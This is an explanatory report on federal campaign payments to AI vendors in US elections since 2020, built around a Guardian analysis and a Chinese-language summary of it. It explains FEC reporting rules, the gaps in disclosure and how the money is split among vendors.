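# The $17 million in AI spending disclosed by US political campaigns

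## What did the September 2026 analysis find?

Candidates for US federal office must report what their campaigns raise and spend to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. In late September 2026 the Guardian reported that, according to these records, 523 federal candidates and campaigns had paid companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020. It counted at least $17 million in payments. Republicans were slightly ahead of Democrats as customers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Democrats used Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, at about twice the Republican rate.

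*美國選戰擁抱 AI 工具 兩黨競總計投入千萬美元* (葉, 2026) summarised the analysis in Chinese for the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media on 30 September. All the Guardian figures cited here come from that second-hand account.

Describing the buyers as "candidates and campaigns" is not quite accurate, because they include the Republican National Committee and groups supporting Donald Trump, which are neither. "AI vendor" has no legal definition, so the total depends a good deal on which companies are counted. For example, AmplifAI, which sells automated text messaging, took in as much as $4.7 million around the 2022 elections, more than a quarter of the $17 million.

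### Committees, disbursements and cycles

In the US, registered bodies called committees raise and spend political money. They include candidates' campaigns, the parties' national organisations, such as the Republican National Committee, and the separate bodies that the parties run for their House and Senate candidates. Companies, unions and interest groups can set up a political action committee (PAC), which may give limited sums to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so it mostly pays for its own advertisements for or against them. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), corporations and very rich individuals have been a major and growing source of election money since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. They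 usually work through super PACs and through "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing the source of the money.

A disbursement is any payment a committee makes, whether for a month's rent or a television campaign. An itemized disbursement is one the committee lists individually, with its payee, date, amount and purpose. Counts like the Guardian's are based on itemized entries, which can be very small. The Dallas Express found a $191.88 payment to Otter.ai for transcription in the filings of Colin Allred, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas and then suspended his campaign. A committee need not itemize its smallest payments, and its report may not show what a consultant bought on its behalf. This is one reason the actual total may be higher, as the words "at least" in the headline indicate.

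An election cycle is the period over which a race's money is counted, and it is named after the election year. For the House it lasts two years, so the 2026 cycle began in January 2025. Senators serve six years and presidents four, but people who add up spending across many races usually sort all of it into two-year cycles. A count that starts in 2020 includes spending from four cycles (2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026). The Guardian published the analysis about five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so it misses the final weeks, when campaigns tend to spend heavily.

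The count excludes state politics because candidates for governor or a state legislature file with state authorities. AI spending in those races is smaller, but 葉 puts 2026 spending at about ten times the 2024 level.

### Chatbots and campaign software

The 523 buyers bought different kinds of products. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI) are general-purpose products that a campaign subscribes to and uses for whatever comes up, as a law firm or a school might. The Republican National Committee is OpenAI's largest customer in the federal filings, and according to 葉 it paid mainly for office operations and research tools, and little for direct political services.

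Specialist campaign vendors sell software for political work. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites Quiller, which is building a fundraising platform meant to cut the time campaigns spend producing emails and texts. Other vendors help campaigns look up likely donors or hold text conversations with voters. AI texting was still fairly new in this year's midterms. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes campaigns experimenting with it to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them.

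Vendors of this kind are part of an older industry. *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending*, a dashboard of what committees paid technology companies in the 2024 cycle, takes up Adam Sheingate's 2016 argument that campaigns are markets for specialised political services as well as electoral organisations. AI is partly a new feature in products that this market already sold.

The two sorts of product also cost very different amounts. A chatbot subscription costs about the same in a small House district as in California, whereas a texting bill generally grows with the list of phone numbers. Some of the money paid to texting companies probably covers message delivery, which has little to do with AI. At least 80 federal campaigns and committees have paid OpenAI since 2024, and together they spent about $50,000, which is 0.3 percent of $17 million.

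The partisan difference in the headline concerns chatbots, on which campaigns have spent very little, while most of the $17 million went to specialist products. The filings show nothing like Republicans paying millions of dollars to OpenAI.

### From automated texts to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Bloomberg Government. The midterms took place that same month, so campaigns paid AmplifAI almost all of its $4.7 million from that cycle before most people had used a chatbot. AmplifAI's users included well-known politicians on the Democratic side: Mark Kelly, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Adam Schiff. Use has declined since.

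The total since 2020 combines two waves of buying. In the first, Democrats paid large sums for automated texting, though few people outside the trade would have called it an AI boom at the time. In the second, many more kinds of buyers have paid much lower prices for chatbots and tools that generate text, images and sound. So neither a large total nor a rising one is enough to show that campaigns have adopted generative AI.

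The 2024 cycle was the first in which campaigns could use the new AI tools from the start. The Social Science Research Council lists three presidential campaigns, those of Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., that offered voters a chatbot version of the candidate. It also lists Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania who used a fully synthetic robocaller. All four candidates got a lot of press coverage, but none won.

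Most of the purchases were for more routine work. Bloomberg Law's *AI Tools Speed Up Campaign Work, Yet Skepticism Slows Adoption* (August 2024) used campaign finance records to report that candidates, PACs and fundraising committees of both parties had spent millions of dollars that cycle on "AI-informed products". The services included drafting copy for digital advertisements and sending texts that encourage people to donate. The term "AI-informed" is broad and would cover a good deal of software that merely contains some machine learning. Still, spending in the millions was on the record two years before the Guardian's count, and the use of AI behind the scenes was already publicly known.

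Earlier in September 2026, the Washington Post also went through the filings and counted 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the current cycle, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). That count is consistent with the Guardian's figure of at least 80 OpenAI customers, which also includes other committees and goes back to 2024.

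### Three kinds of AI money

The $17 million is what campaigns paid for AI tools. It is separate from two other kinds of spending covered in the many news stories about AI and money in the 2026 elections: what campaigns paid to show advertisements made with AI, and what AI companies and their owners paid to influence elections.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising, keeps a list of advertisements generated or enhanced with AI. Its release of 4 September, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), counted at least 164 of these advertisements and at least $80 million spent on them. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total. Both figures measure spending on airtime, which goes to broadcasters and online platforms,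 not AI companies. A campaign would also have to pay for airtime to show an advertisement filmed by a camera crew.

An AI-generated advertisement can cost almost nothing to make. According to 葉, federal filings show that committees paid only about $1,400 to ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, and about $1,600 to the image generator Midjourney. These are two of the best-known generative media tools, in an election with tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI-made advertising. The payments do not measure how much material committees produced, because committees can also get it made in other ways, such as through consultants. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said that AI-generated advertisements are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee had by then made more than half a dozen aimed at Democrats.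 A committee that replaces a film crew with a subscription will report less spending, so small payments to AI vendors are weak evidence that campaigns make little use of AI.

According to the Campaign Legal Center, AI developers and a few individuals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. They wanted to elect candidates who would favour their preferred policies. That is more than ten times what the Guardian found campaigns had paid AI vendors over a much longer period.

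The same company can be both a vendor and a donor. Anthropic is a vendor when a Senate campaign subscribes to Claude, and it also donated $20 million to a group called Public First Action. A news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that the group may use the gift to educate the public about AI policy but not for political purposes. A headline containing "Anthropic", "Democrats" and "millions" could be about either the sales or the donation, so the two are easy to confuse.

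AI super PACs have funded ads for candidates of both parties, so industry money does not simply follow the partisan pattern in campaigns' chatbot choices. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another presented Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate can receive this kind of help without ever buying an AI product, and the law forbids the super PAC to coordinate it with the candidate. A campaign's choice between ChatGPT and Claude is therefore poor evidence of which AI company, if any, is backing it.

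Washington lobbyists also took in almost $130 million in one year for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government, but none of that is election spending.

### The average of $32,500

The $17 million averages out to about $32,500 for each of the 523 buyers, but probably very few campaigns spent close to that amount.

Chatbot customers spent far less than the supposed average of $32,500. OpenAI received $50,000 from at least 80 campaigns and committees, or no more than about $625 each on average. Even the largest of these buyers, the Republican National Committee, paid OpenAI less than $10,000. The campaign of Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, spent the most on Anthropic's products, at a little over $4,000. Allred's transcription bill was about $190.

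A few buyers of specialist software spent far more than the average. Committees reported paying roughly $300,000 in the 2026 cycle to Daisychain, an AI texting service for Democrats, and more than half of that came from the Senate campaign of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan. His campaign's payments to Daisychain, more than $150,000, are over four times the average amount a buyer has paid to all AI vendors since 2020. The average also depends heavily on which vendors the Guardian included. Excluding AmplifAI's receipts from the 2022 cycle, while keeping the number of buyers the same, lowers it to about $23,500.

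Because the payments were so uneven, the median would describe the ordinary campaign better than the average. Half of the buyers spent more than the median and half spent less, and it is very probably a small fraction of the $32,500 average. For example, if 500 of the 523 buyers had spent $1,000 each and the other 23 had spent about $717,000 each, the total would still be $17 million and the average $32,500, but the median would be $1,000.

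## How does a payment for AI reach the public record, and what is missed?

Suppose a House candidate's campaign subscribes to a chatbot for $20 a month, tax included, and pays with its credit card. The treasurer enters each charge in the campaign's books, but nothing is public at this stage. Committees must record every disbursement and its purpose, which the FEC's *Purposes of disbursement* defines as a brief but specific description of why the committee spent the money.

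The campaign files a report with the FEC several times a year. It reports its running costs as a single total, "operating expenditures", on line 17 of the form for House and Senate candidates. Schedule B lists the itemized payments in that total. *Operating expenditures*, an FEC guidance page for candidates' committees, gives the example of a $7,890.13 payment to Colonial Communications for a "media advertisement". A payment too small for Schedule B is still included in the line 17 total, which may run to millions of dollars, but its payee is not named.

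The FEC then puts the reports into an online database that anyone can search by payee, committee, date or purpose. To estimate AI spending, an analyst searches for a name such as "OpenAI" and adds up the payments. The form has no box for AI, so the analyst has to know which companies to look for and what names committees might use for them. One committee might write "OpenAI" and another "ChatGPT", and a subscription bought through a phone's app store may appear as a payment to Apple.

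A search for "AI" in the purpose column would miss most subscriptions, so an analyst has to rely on company names. The FEC asks committees to consider whether an outsider could easily tell from the payee's name and the stated purpose why they made the payment. It lists "Software" and "Subscription" as adequate purposes, and "Technology", "Outreach" and "Voter Contact" as too vague. The lists date from August 2018 and do not mention AI. They are not exhaustive, so a committee could write "AI software", but "Software" next to OpenAI's name is enough.

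### The $200 threshold

A committee has to list a payment only if the payment exceeds $200 or brings the committee's total payments to that payee above $200. For candidates, the total covers the whole election cycle. A campaign that pays $20 a month for a chatbot therefore doesn't have to list a payment until the eleventh, which brings the total to $220. If the campaign subscribed in January 2026, the eleventh payment fell in November, the month of the election. It could leave out the first ten payments, in which case the public record shows $20 of the $220 it spent. If it subscribed in February, it had made only ten payments by the end of November and did not have to name the chatbot company.

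The rule is slightly different for PACs, whose count runs by calendar year, according to the FEC's *Operating expenditures* page on PAC forms. A PAC that starts a monthly subscription in March makes ten payments by December, and its count returns to zero in January. The FEC also applies the calendar year to party committees.

Campaigns that spend more on AI pass the threshold quickly. A campaign with five $20 monthly subscriptions from the same company passes it with the third bill, and one that pays $240 upfront for a year must list the payment immediately. The rule therefore mostly hides spending by campaigns in which only one or two people use a chatbot, and many committees list such payments anyway. Colin Allred's campaign reported paying Otter.ai $191.88, which is below the threshold on its own, so the campaign either had made other payments to Otter.ai or listed this one voluntarily.

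The threshold has little effect on the $17 million total, but it could have a much larger effect on counts of how many campaigns use a particular chatbot, including counts by party. If a thousand more campaigns had each paid an AI company $200 without listing it, they would add $200,000 to the total, or about 1.2 percent. Another 80 OpenAI customers with $200 each in unlisted payments would add only $16,000 to the roughly $50,000 on record, but they would about double the number of customers that the Guardian found.

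### Card bills and staff expenses

Campaigns often buy software with a credit card. If a campaign's report showed only a payment to American Express, nobody could find the subscription by searching for the company that sold it. Under the FEC's *Interpretive rule on reporting ultimate payees of political committee disbursements* (2013), a committee that itemizes a payment to a card company must add a "memo entry" for any vendor whose charges exceed $200. This extra line names the actual seller and gives the date, amount and purpose of the purchase.

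The same rule applies when a press secretary pays for Claude with her own card and claims the money back. The committee reports the reimbursement to her, and must also name Anthropic once her payments to the company pass $200. If a candidate pays out of pocket and never claims the money back, the committee must still report the spending as its own, because the law treats candidates as agents of their own campaigns.

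The FEC checks some of this reporting. According to the Federal Register's *Reporting Ultimate Payees of Political Committee Disbursements* (2013), FEC staff have written to candidates' committees about missing vendor names on card bills and staff reimbursements since the 1983–84 cycle. They began writing to parties and PACs about staff reimbursements in the 2005–06 cycle, and began regularly sending letters about candidates' own spending only with the 2013 rule.

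In principle, paying by card does not hide an AI purchase of any size, but some committees will fail to file the memo entries, and analysts can leave out those that are filed. A memo entry details a payment that the report has already counted, so people adding up a committee's total spending normally exclude memo entries to avoid double counting. Anyone who did the same when searching for OpenAI would miss many of the subscriptions. 葉's summary does not indicate how the Guardian treated memo entries.

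### What consultants buy

A much larger gap comes from payments to subvendors, the companies that a campaign's consultants pay on its behalf. Suppose a campaign hires a digital agency for $50,000, and the agency uses its own ChatGPT and Midjourney accounts to write the campaign's emails and make its images. The campaign reports $50,000 to the agency for "digital consulting", a description the FEC accepts. The campaign's report doesn't mention OpenAI or Midjourney, however much the agency paid them. An agency with one account and ten clients might not be able to tell how much of the bill is for each campaign.

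This practice goes back to the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 1983-25* (1983), which let Walter Mondale's campaign for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination report its payments to a media firm, Consultants '84, without listing what the firm then spent on production and airtime. The commissioners gave weight to several facts: the firm was a separate corporation, its two principals held no staff position in the campaign, it was negotiating with the campaign at arm's length, and it expected to have other clients. The campaign still had to adequately describe the purpose of each payment to the firm.

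The FEC did not change this opinion when it wrote the 2013 rule on ultimate payees. The Federal Register text expressly excludes purchases that a vendor makes from subvendors for a committee. The FEC reasoned that the relationship between a committee and its vendors raises different issues. A campaign therefore does not have to name Anthropic when its consultant spends $30,000 on Claude, even though it must name the company when it reimburses its press secretary for $300 of Claude.

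The amount of AI spending missed in this way is unknown, but much campaign money passes through consultants. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) counted more than 570 campaigns that sent over half of their spending in the 2020 cycle to a single vendor. CREW says in *FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes* that the vendors likely distributed this money to other contractors, but it could not trace the money without itemized reports. Some consultants also say that the filings understate how much campaigns use AI. Spending on generative tools seems especially likely to be missed, since campaigns commonly hire outside firms to write copy and produce advertisements.

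### The complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign

The best-documented dispute over subvendors involves far more money than any AI bill. In July 2020 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that brings election-law cases, filed an FEC complaint against Donald Trump's re-election campaign and a joint fundraising committee. It alleged that they had hidden payments to suppliers and staff by sending the money through two firms, American Made Media Consultants and Parscale Strategy. The second firm belonged to Brad Parscale, who had been Trump's campaign manager and has close ties to Campaign Nucleus, one of the companies in the Guardian's AI count.

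The complaint included a software company, Phunware, which built the campaign's mobile app. Phunware told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, that American Made Media had paid it $3 million in 2019. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Campaign Obscured $170 Million in Payments, Complaint Says* (2020), no payments to Phunware appeared in the FEC disclosures. The payment came to light only because Phunware had to report to a different regulator. Phunware's contract was for an app, not for AI, but a $3 million AI contract routed the same way could go uncounted, and it would equal more than a sixth of the Guardian's $17 million total.

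The legal question was whether the 1983 opinion protected these arrangements. Campaign Legal Center's *Challenging the FEC’s Dismissal of Campaign Finance Disclosure Violations* argues that a committee must name the final recipient if the firm in between is not at arm's length from the committee or only passes the money on. The group alleged that both were true here. Campaign officials had apparently created American Made Media, and Parscale Strategy reportedly paid the salaries of several people who worked for the campaign. According to the complaint, as reported by Bloomberg, American Made Media's listed directors were the campaign's assistant treasurer and one of its lawyers. Mondale's media firm had no such ties to his campaign.

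Parscale called the complaint "political theater". According to Gephardt Daily's *Watchdog accuses Trump campaign of laundering $170M in campaign funds*, campaign communications director Tim Murtaugh described American Made Media as an ordinary vendor that arranged and made media purchases and earned no commissions or fees.

The FEC's general counsel recommended an investigation, which requires the votes of four of the six commissioners, but in May 2022 they split 3–3. They then voted 4–2 to close the file (Garr, 2022, *District Court grants Commission’s motion to dismiss in CLC v. FEC (22-1976)*). The three who had opposed an investigation called the legal support for the case "remarkably thin" and objected that the facts were inferred from press reports with anonymous sources. They also argued that such a large investigation could take an outsized share of the agency's resources, and that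 the FEC had not acted against many other campaigns with similar arrangements.

The Campaign Legal Center, which by then put the amount at about $782 million, sued and lost twice. In *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the dismissal because the three commissioners had relied partly on their discretion over which cases to pursue, not only on their reading of the law (FEC, 2024). Neither the commissioners as a body nor the courts decided whether the campaign should have named its subvendors. As a result, even payments made through a firm with close ties to a campaign may not appear in the filings.

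The FEC's *Comments sought on petition to require disclosure of ultimate payees* (2021) describes a proposal to change the rule, from the Campaign Legal Center and a science policy centre at Duke University. It would require committees to itemize everything that agents, contractors, vendors and subvendors spend on their behalf. That would bring a consultant's AI bills into the record, at least where the consultant bought the tool for a particular campaign. CREW supported a change, and when the three commissioners explained their votes in June 2022, they cited a related pending petition as a sign that the rules were unsettled.

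### AI inside office software

Some AI comes with products that campaigns would have bought anyway. Google includes its assistant Gemini in paid versions of Workspace, its package of email, documents and storage. A campaign that pays for Workspace to get email addresses also gets Gemini, and it reports a payment to Google for "software" or "subscription". The entry looks the same whether the staff use Gemini all day or have never opened it. The Democratic National Committee is among the political organisations that use Gemini.

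Analysts have no good way to count AI that is bundled with other software. Google also sells campaigns a large amount of online advertising, so counting every payment to Google as AI spending would far outweigh everything else in the total. Counting only its software bills would still treat email and storage as AI. Excluding Google would miss a campaign that uses only Gemini, while still counting one that pays separately for ChatGPT. Microsoft's office software raises the same problem. Even perfect disclosure would not solve it, because the campaign itself may have no separate price for the AI.

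### Texting companies counted as AI

The opposite error is to count money that did not buy AI, which can happen when one payment covers several things. Suppose a texting company charges a campaign $10,000, of which $9,500 is for delivering messages and $500 is for a feature that drafts replies with AI. The campaign reports one payment of $10,000 for text messages. An analyst who has listed that company as an AI vendor will count the whole $10,000 as AI spending, because the filing does not show the split.

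葉 describes Prompt.io as a long-established texting supplier that received $375,000 in the 2026 cycle and more than $500,000 in the 2022 cycle. Together with AmplifAI's $4.7 million from 2022, this brings the total for the two texting companies to about $5.6 million, or roughly a third of the $17 million. A More Affordable California, a PAC backed by Uber, also paid Prompt.io more than $1 million in 2026. It is unclear whether the Guardian's total includes that payment. If it does, one committee's spending on texting accounts for about 6 percent of the total.

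A list of vendors can also overstate AI spending, because many software companies have added AI to older products in the past few years. If an analyst lists such a company for what it sells in 2026 and counts every payment to it since 2020, the total will include purchases made before the company added AI.

The Guardian's article does not explain how the newspaper picked vendors, whether it counted only part of some bills, or from what date it counted each company. The companies named in the article suggest a broad definition. They include providers of chatbots, texting services, a platform for contacting voters, a donor research tool, and voice and image generators, but not Google or Microsoft. Since the filings do not divide a bill into its parts, the Guardian most likely counted each payment in full.

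A narrower definition of AI would produce a much smaller total. The sums that 葉 gives for OpenAI, xAI, ElevenLabs and Midjourney add up to about $58,000. Anthropic would add to that, though its largest federal customer paid only a little over $4,000. Competent analysts searching the same public records could therefore report either $17 million or only tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending on whether they count automated texting as AI.

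The words "at least" in the Guardian's figure are correct for payments to the listed companies but less certain for spending on AI, because ordinary message delivery may make up a large part of the total. The AI payments missing from the total may well exceed the non-AI spending included in it, but nobody can show this from the filings.

### What the calendar hides

The last gap comes from the reporting timetable. House and Senate campaigns file quarterly. Their reports for April to June were out by mid-July, when Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) drew on second-quarter filings. Reports for July to September were not due until 15 October, about two weeks after the Guardian published. On 30 October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) used third-quarter filings to trace spending by pro-AI groups. Post-election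 reports were due on 3 December.

The Guardian published its count five weeks before election day, but for most candidates the data probably ended on 30 June, so the count leaves out the last four months before the vote. Candidates with summer primaries, however, file an extra report beforehand, and the national party committees report monthly, so their figures could run to the end of August.

The missing months make comparisons between cycles unreliable. Prompt.io received more than $500,000 in the 2022 cycle and $375,000 in the 2026 cycle, but the apparent decline may only reflect when the payments were counted. If the 2026 figure covers only 18 of the cycle's 24 months, the same monthly rate would bring it to $500,000 by the end, and campaigns normally send more texts as an election approaches. Growth is probably understated for the same reason. Payments to Daisychain had already reached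 about six times their 2024 level of $50,000 before the busiest months were on record.

No updated total for payments to AI vendors seems to have appeared since. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a newer figure of $137 million on 21 October, but for advertisements. The post-election reports are now due, so an analyst could repeat the Guardian's search for nearly the whole 2026 cycle, though some campaigns' final payments will appear only in later reports.

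## Which companies received the money?

Most of the money with a known recipient went to companies that send text messages. AmplifAI took in about 28 percent of the $17 million in a single election cycle, more than ninety times what OpenAI received from all its federal customers.

葉's summary lists ten companies that federal committees paid. The table shows each amount as a share of the $17 million. Payments listed without an election cycle could date from any year since 2020.

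| Company | Product | Cycle | Amount | Share of $17 million | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmplifAI | Automated texting | 2022 | Up to $4.7 million | 28% | Democrats, including Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff |
| Prompt.io | Texting | 2022 | Over $500,000 | 3% | Not named |
| Prompt.io | Texting | 2026 | $375,000 | 2.2% | Not named |
| Daisychain | AI texting | 2024 | About $50,000 | 0.3% | Democrats |
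| Daisychain | AI texting | 2026 | About $300,000 | 1.8% | Democrats; over half from Abdul El-Sayed |
| Campaign Nucleus | Voter contact | Not given | Six figures from committees, five figures from candidates | Unknown | Republican National Committee, pro-Trump PACs, Mike Johnson, Kari Lake |
| OpenAI | Chatbot | Since 2024 | About $50,000 | 0.3% | At least 80 campaigns and committees |
| Anthropic | Chatbot | 2026 | No total given | Unknown | At least 65 candidates and committees |
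| xAI | Chatbot | Not given | About $5,000 | 0.03% | Almost all Republican |
| DonorAtlas | Donor research | Not given | Almost $4,000 | 0.02% | California Democratic Party |
| Midjourney | Images | Not given | About $1,600 | 0.01% | Not named |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | Not given | About $1,400 | 0.01% | Not named |

The dollar amounts in the table add up to just under $6 million, or about 35 percent of the total. That leaves roughly $11 million without a named recipient.

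### The other $11 million

Campaign Nucleus and Anthropic, the two companies without a total, probably account for only a small part of the gap. Campaign Nucleus would have received $1.2 million if the Republican National Committee and the pro-Trump PACs together paid it $1 million, the top of the six-figure range, and Johnson's and Lake's campaigns paid it $100,000 each. Anthropic would have received $260,000 if each of its 65 known customers spent $4,000, about as much as the largest of them did. These generous guesses add about $1.5 million and still leave more than half of the $17 million unexplained. The gap would be somewhat smaller if each PAC paid Campaign Nucleus a six-figure sum of its own.

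A more likely explanation is that the texting companies also received a lot of money in cycles that 葉 doesn't cover. The summary gives AmplifAI's receipts for 2022 only, but two of its best-known users, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, ran for president in 2020 and were not on the ballot in 2022. This is only a hint, because committees keep spending between elections. But the market for political texting grew greatly in 2020, when candidates struggled to connect with voters, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. If AmplifAI received as much in 2020 as in 2022, and half as much in 2024, that would account for another $7 million. Prompt.io's receipts for 2020 and 2024 are also missing.

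Some of the gap probably comes from the 2024 cycle. Bloomberg Law found that committees had spent millions on "AI-informed products" in that cycle by August 2024, but 葉 gives only one amount specifically for 2024, Daisychain's $50,000. The two counts may have included different companies, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much is missing.

The rest presumably went to companies that the Guardian's analysis leaves out. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier wrote that analysis, according to Schneier on Security's *Essays Tagged "Guardian"*. Their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security had already listed several AI companies that work for campaigns. Besides DonorAtlas and Quiller, the list included Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI, which generate online advertisements, and RivalMind AI, which automates dossiers on candidates. They may well have searched the filings for these names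 too. Still, a handful of startups would need very large sales to account for the rest, and Quiller was still building its platform when the essay came out.

### Which company is AmplifAI?

The largest recipient, spelled "AmplifAI" in the summary, is also the hardest to identify. It is probably Amplify.ai, which sells automated conversations over messaging services. That is much closer to 葉's description of a texting supplier to Democratic campaigns than the business of the company actually called AmplifAI, which sells software for managing call-centre staff. The payee's address in the FEC filings would be better evidence than a similar name.

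The spelling matters when checking the $4.7 million, because a search for "AmplifAI" alone might find nothing. A looser search would bring in companies unrelated to AI, because "Amplify" is a common business name.

AmplifAI's reported total is "up to" $4.7 million, so the true figure may be lower. No other vendor's figure affects the overall total as much. If AmplifAI had received $4 million, for example, the $700,000 difference would be larger than what Prompt.io and Daisychain together received in the 2026 cycle.

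### Companies that sell to one party

FEC filings give a payee's name and address but not its owners, so evidence of a company's party ties has to come from its customers, investors and leaders. Some specialist vendors clearly work for one party. Daisychain's AI texting service is designed for Democrats, and Campaign Nucleus, a company close to Brad Parscale, is the main one Republicans use to contact voters with AI. Campaigns have good reason to avoid a vendor that also works for the other party, because they give it their lists of voters and donors.

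Prompt.io is harder to place, because 葉 does not name any candidate among its customers.

Far more of the traceable money came from Democrats than from Republicans. AmplifAI and Daisychain together received about $5 million, mostly or entirely from the Democratic side. On the Republican side, Campaign Nucleus probably received more than $100,000 and perhaps more than $1 million. Even $1 million would be about a fifth of what the other two companies received.

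This does not mean that Democrats are keener on AI. *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending* notes that Democrats raised substantially more than Republicans through campaigns and parties in the 2024 cycle, while Republicans had the advantage in super PACs and other outside spending. Campaigns and parties do much of the texting, so the party with more money in those accounts would probably spend more on texting, regardless of its view of AI. The comparison also relies mainly on AmplifAI's receipts from one cycle. In the 2026 cycle, Daisychain's $300,000 could easily be less than what Republicans paid Campaign Nucleus.

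Democrats also have more companies to buy from. Schneier and Sanders describe an investment gap between the two parties' technology companies. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a significant focus on AI, reports investing $50 million since 2017. That is about three times what all federal committees paid AI vendors in the Guardian's count, although much of the $50 million went to products other than AI. Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, has announced one investment since 2022, of $50,000. The Center for Campaign Innovation, also on the Republican side, funds research and events but does not invest in companies.

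Republicans can buy AI services from consultants instead. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to create hundreds of versions of an advertisement for its clients and to help with strategy, targeting and data analysis. A search for AI vendors would miss this and other spending through consultants.

### Images, voices and donor research

Midjourney and ElevenLabs together received about $3,000 from federal committees, less than 0.02 percent of the total. Low prices explain some of this. A campaign that pays $10 a month for an image generator needs 21 months to pass the $200 threshold, most of an election cycle.

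Campaigns can also make images with ChatGPT or Grok instead of a separate image generator. The filings would show a payment to OpenAI or xAI, but not whether the campaign used the product for images, emails or both.

DonorAtlas received almost $4,000 from the California Democratic Party. 葉 calls the product a voter research tool, but Schneier and Sanders say it automates the collection of data on potential donors, which fits the name better. The payment is small for this kind of work. The National Republican Senatorial Committee also uses AI to find new small donors and analyse data, according to Axios, but 葉's summary does not show which products, if any, the committee bought for this.

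### Did spending rise or move to newer companies?

Among texting companies, AmplifAI and Prompt.io received about $5.2 million in the 2022 cycle, and Prompt.io and Daisychain had received $675,000 in the 2026 cycle by the time of the Guardian's count. These figures are not directly comparable because the 2026 figure leaves out the last months before the election and any payments to AmplifAI, whose use has declined by an unknown amount. If AmplifAI received $2 million in 2026, for example, the 2026 total would be about $2.7 million.

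Daisychain's growth is too small to show that AmplifAI's customers moved there. Its receipts rose by about $250,000 between 2024 and 2026, roughly 5 percent of what AmplifAI received in 2022. At least $150,000 of the increase came from the campaign of El-Sayed, who was not a candidate in 2024. Daisychain's other federal customers paid less than $150,000 in total, so without his campaign, its receipts would have at most tripled instead of growing sixfold.

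Some of the business may have gone to newer companies that 葉 doesn't mention. WNYC describes two. Convos helped with 10 political campaigns in its first year and aimed to work with more than 100 in its second. It had reached about half that target when the story came out. Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts in a year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations with voters. At an assumed price of two cents a message, those texts would cost $50,000, the same as the total paid to OpenAI in the federal filings.

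It is unclear how much of this business would appear in the FEC's records, because Convos and Vector may also work for state and local candidates and may bill some campaigns' consultants instead of the campaigns themselves. Both companies also have an interest in sounding successful. Still, their growth suggests that AI texting is spreading, even if total payments to the older texting companies have fallen. Competition among several small companies could also lower prices, so campaigns might send more AI texts while spending less on them.

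The published figures do not show whether total federal campaign spending on AI was higher or lower in 2026 than in 2022. The Guardian's total combines all the years since 2020, and the published breakdown covers two cycles for Prompt.io and Daisychain but only one for AmplifAI. Measuring a trend would require the amount for each cycle, using the same list of companies throughout.

### Why dollars are a poor measure of use

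If a campaign replaced a $100,000-a-year texting contract with ten chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, its annual spending on AI vendors would fall to $2,400. Judged by spending alone, the campaign would seem to have almost stopped using AI, even though ten staff members could now use it every day for research, speeches and emails.

The $50,000 OpenAI received would pay for 2,500 months of use at $20 a month, enough for about 200 people for a year. Larger business subscriptions cost more than $20, so the actual number of users is probably lower, though still large for the amount spent. El-Sayed's campaign spent three times what OpenAI received on Daisychain alone.

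Surveys suggest that AI use is much more widespread than the payments imply. Schneier and Sanders cite a survey finding that most firms belonging to members of the American Association of Political Consultants use AI regularly. In another survey, by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87 percent of campaign professionals used AI daily or several times a week. The newsletter invited people to respond, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. Even a much lower share, however, could be far above what one would guess from $50,000 in payments to OpenAI.

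Some campaign professionals use AI tools that a search for AI vendors would miss. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 29 percent of respondents used custom or internal AI tools. If a campaign's own staff build a tool, most of the cost may appear as salaries, and any cloud costs may appear as payments to Amazon or Google. An analyst wouldn't count either as AI spending without knowing what the payment was for.

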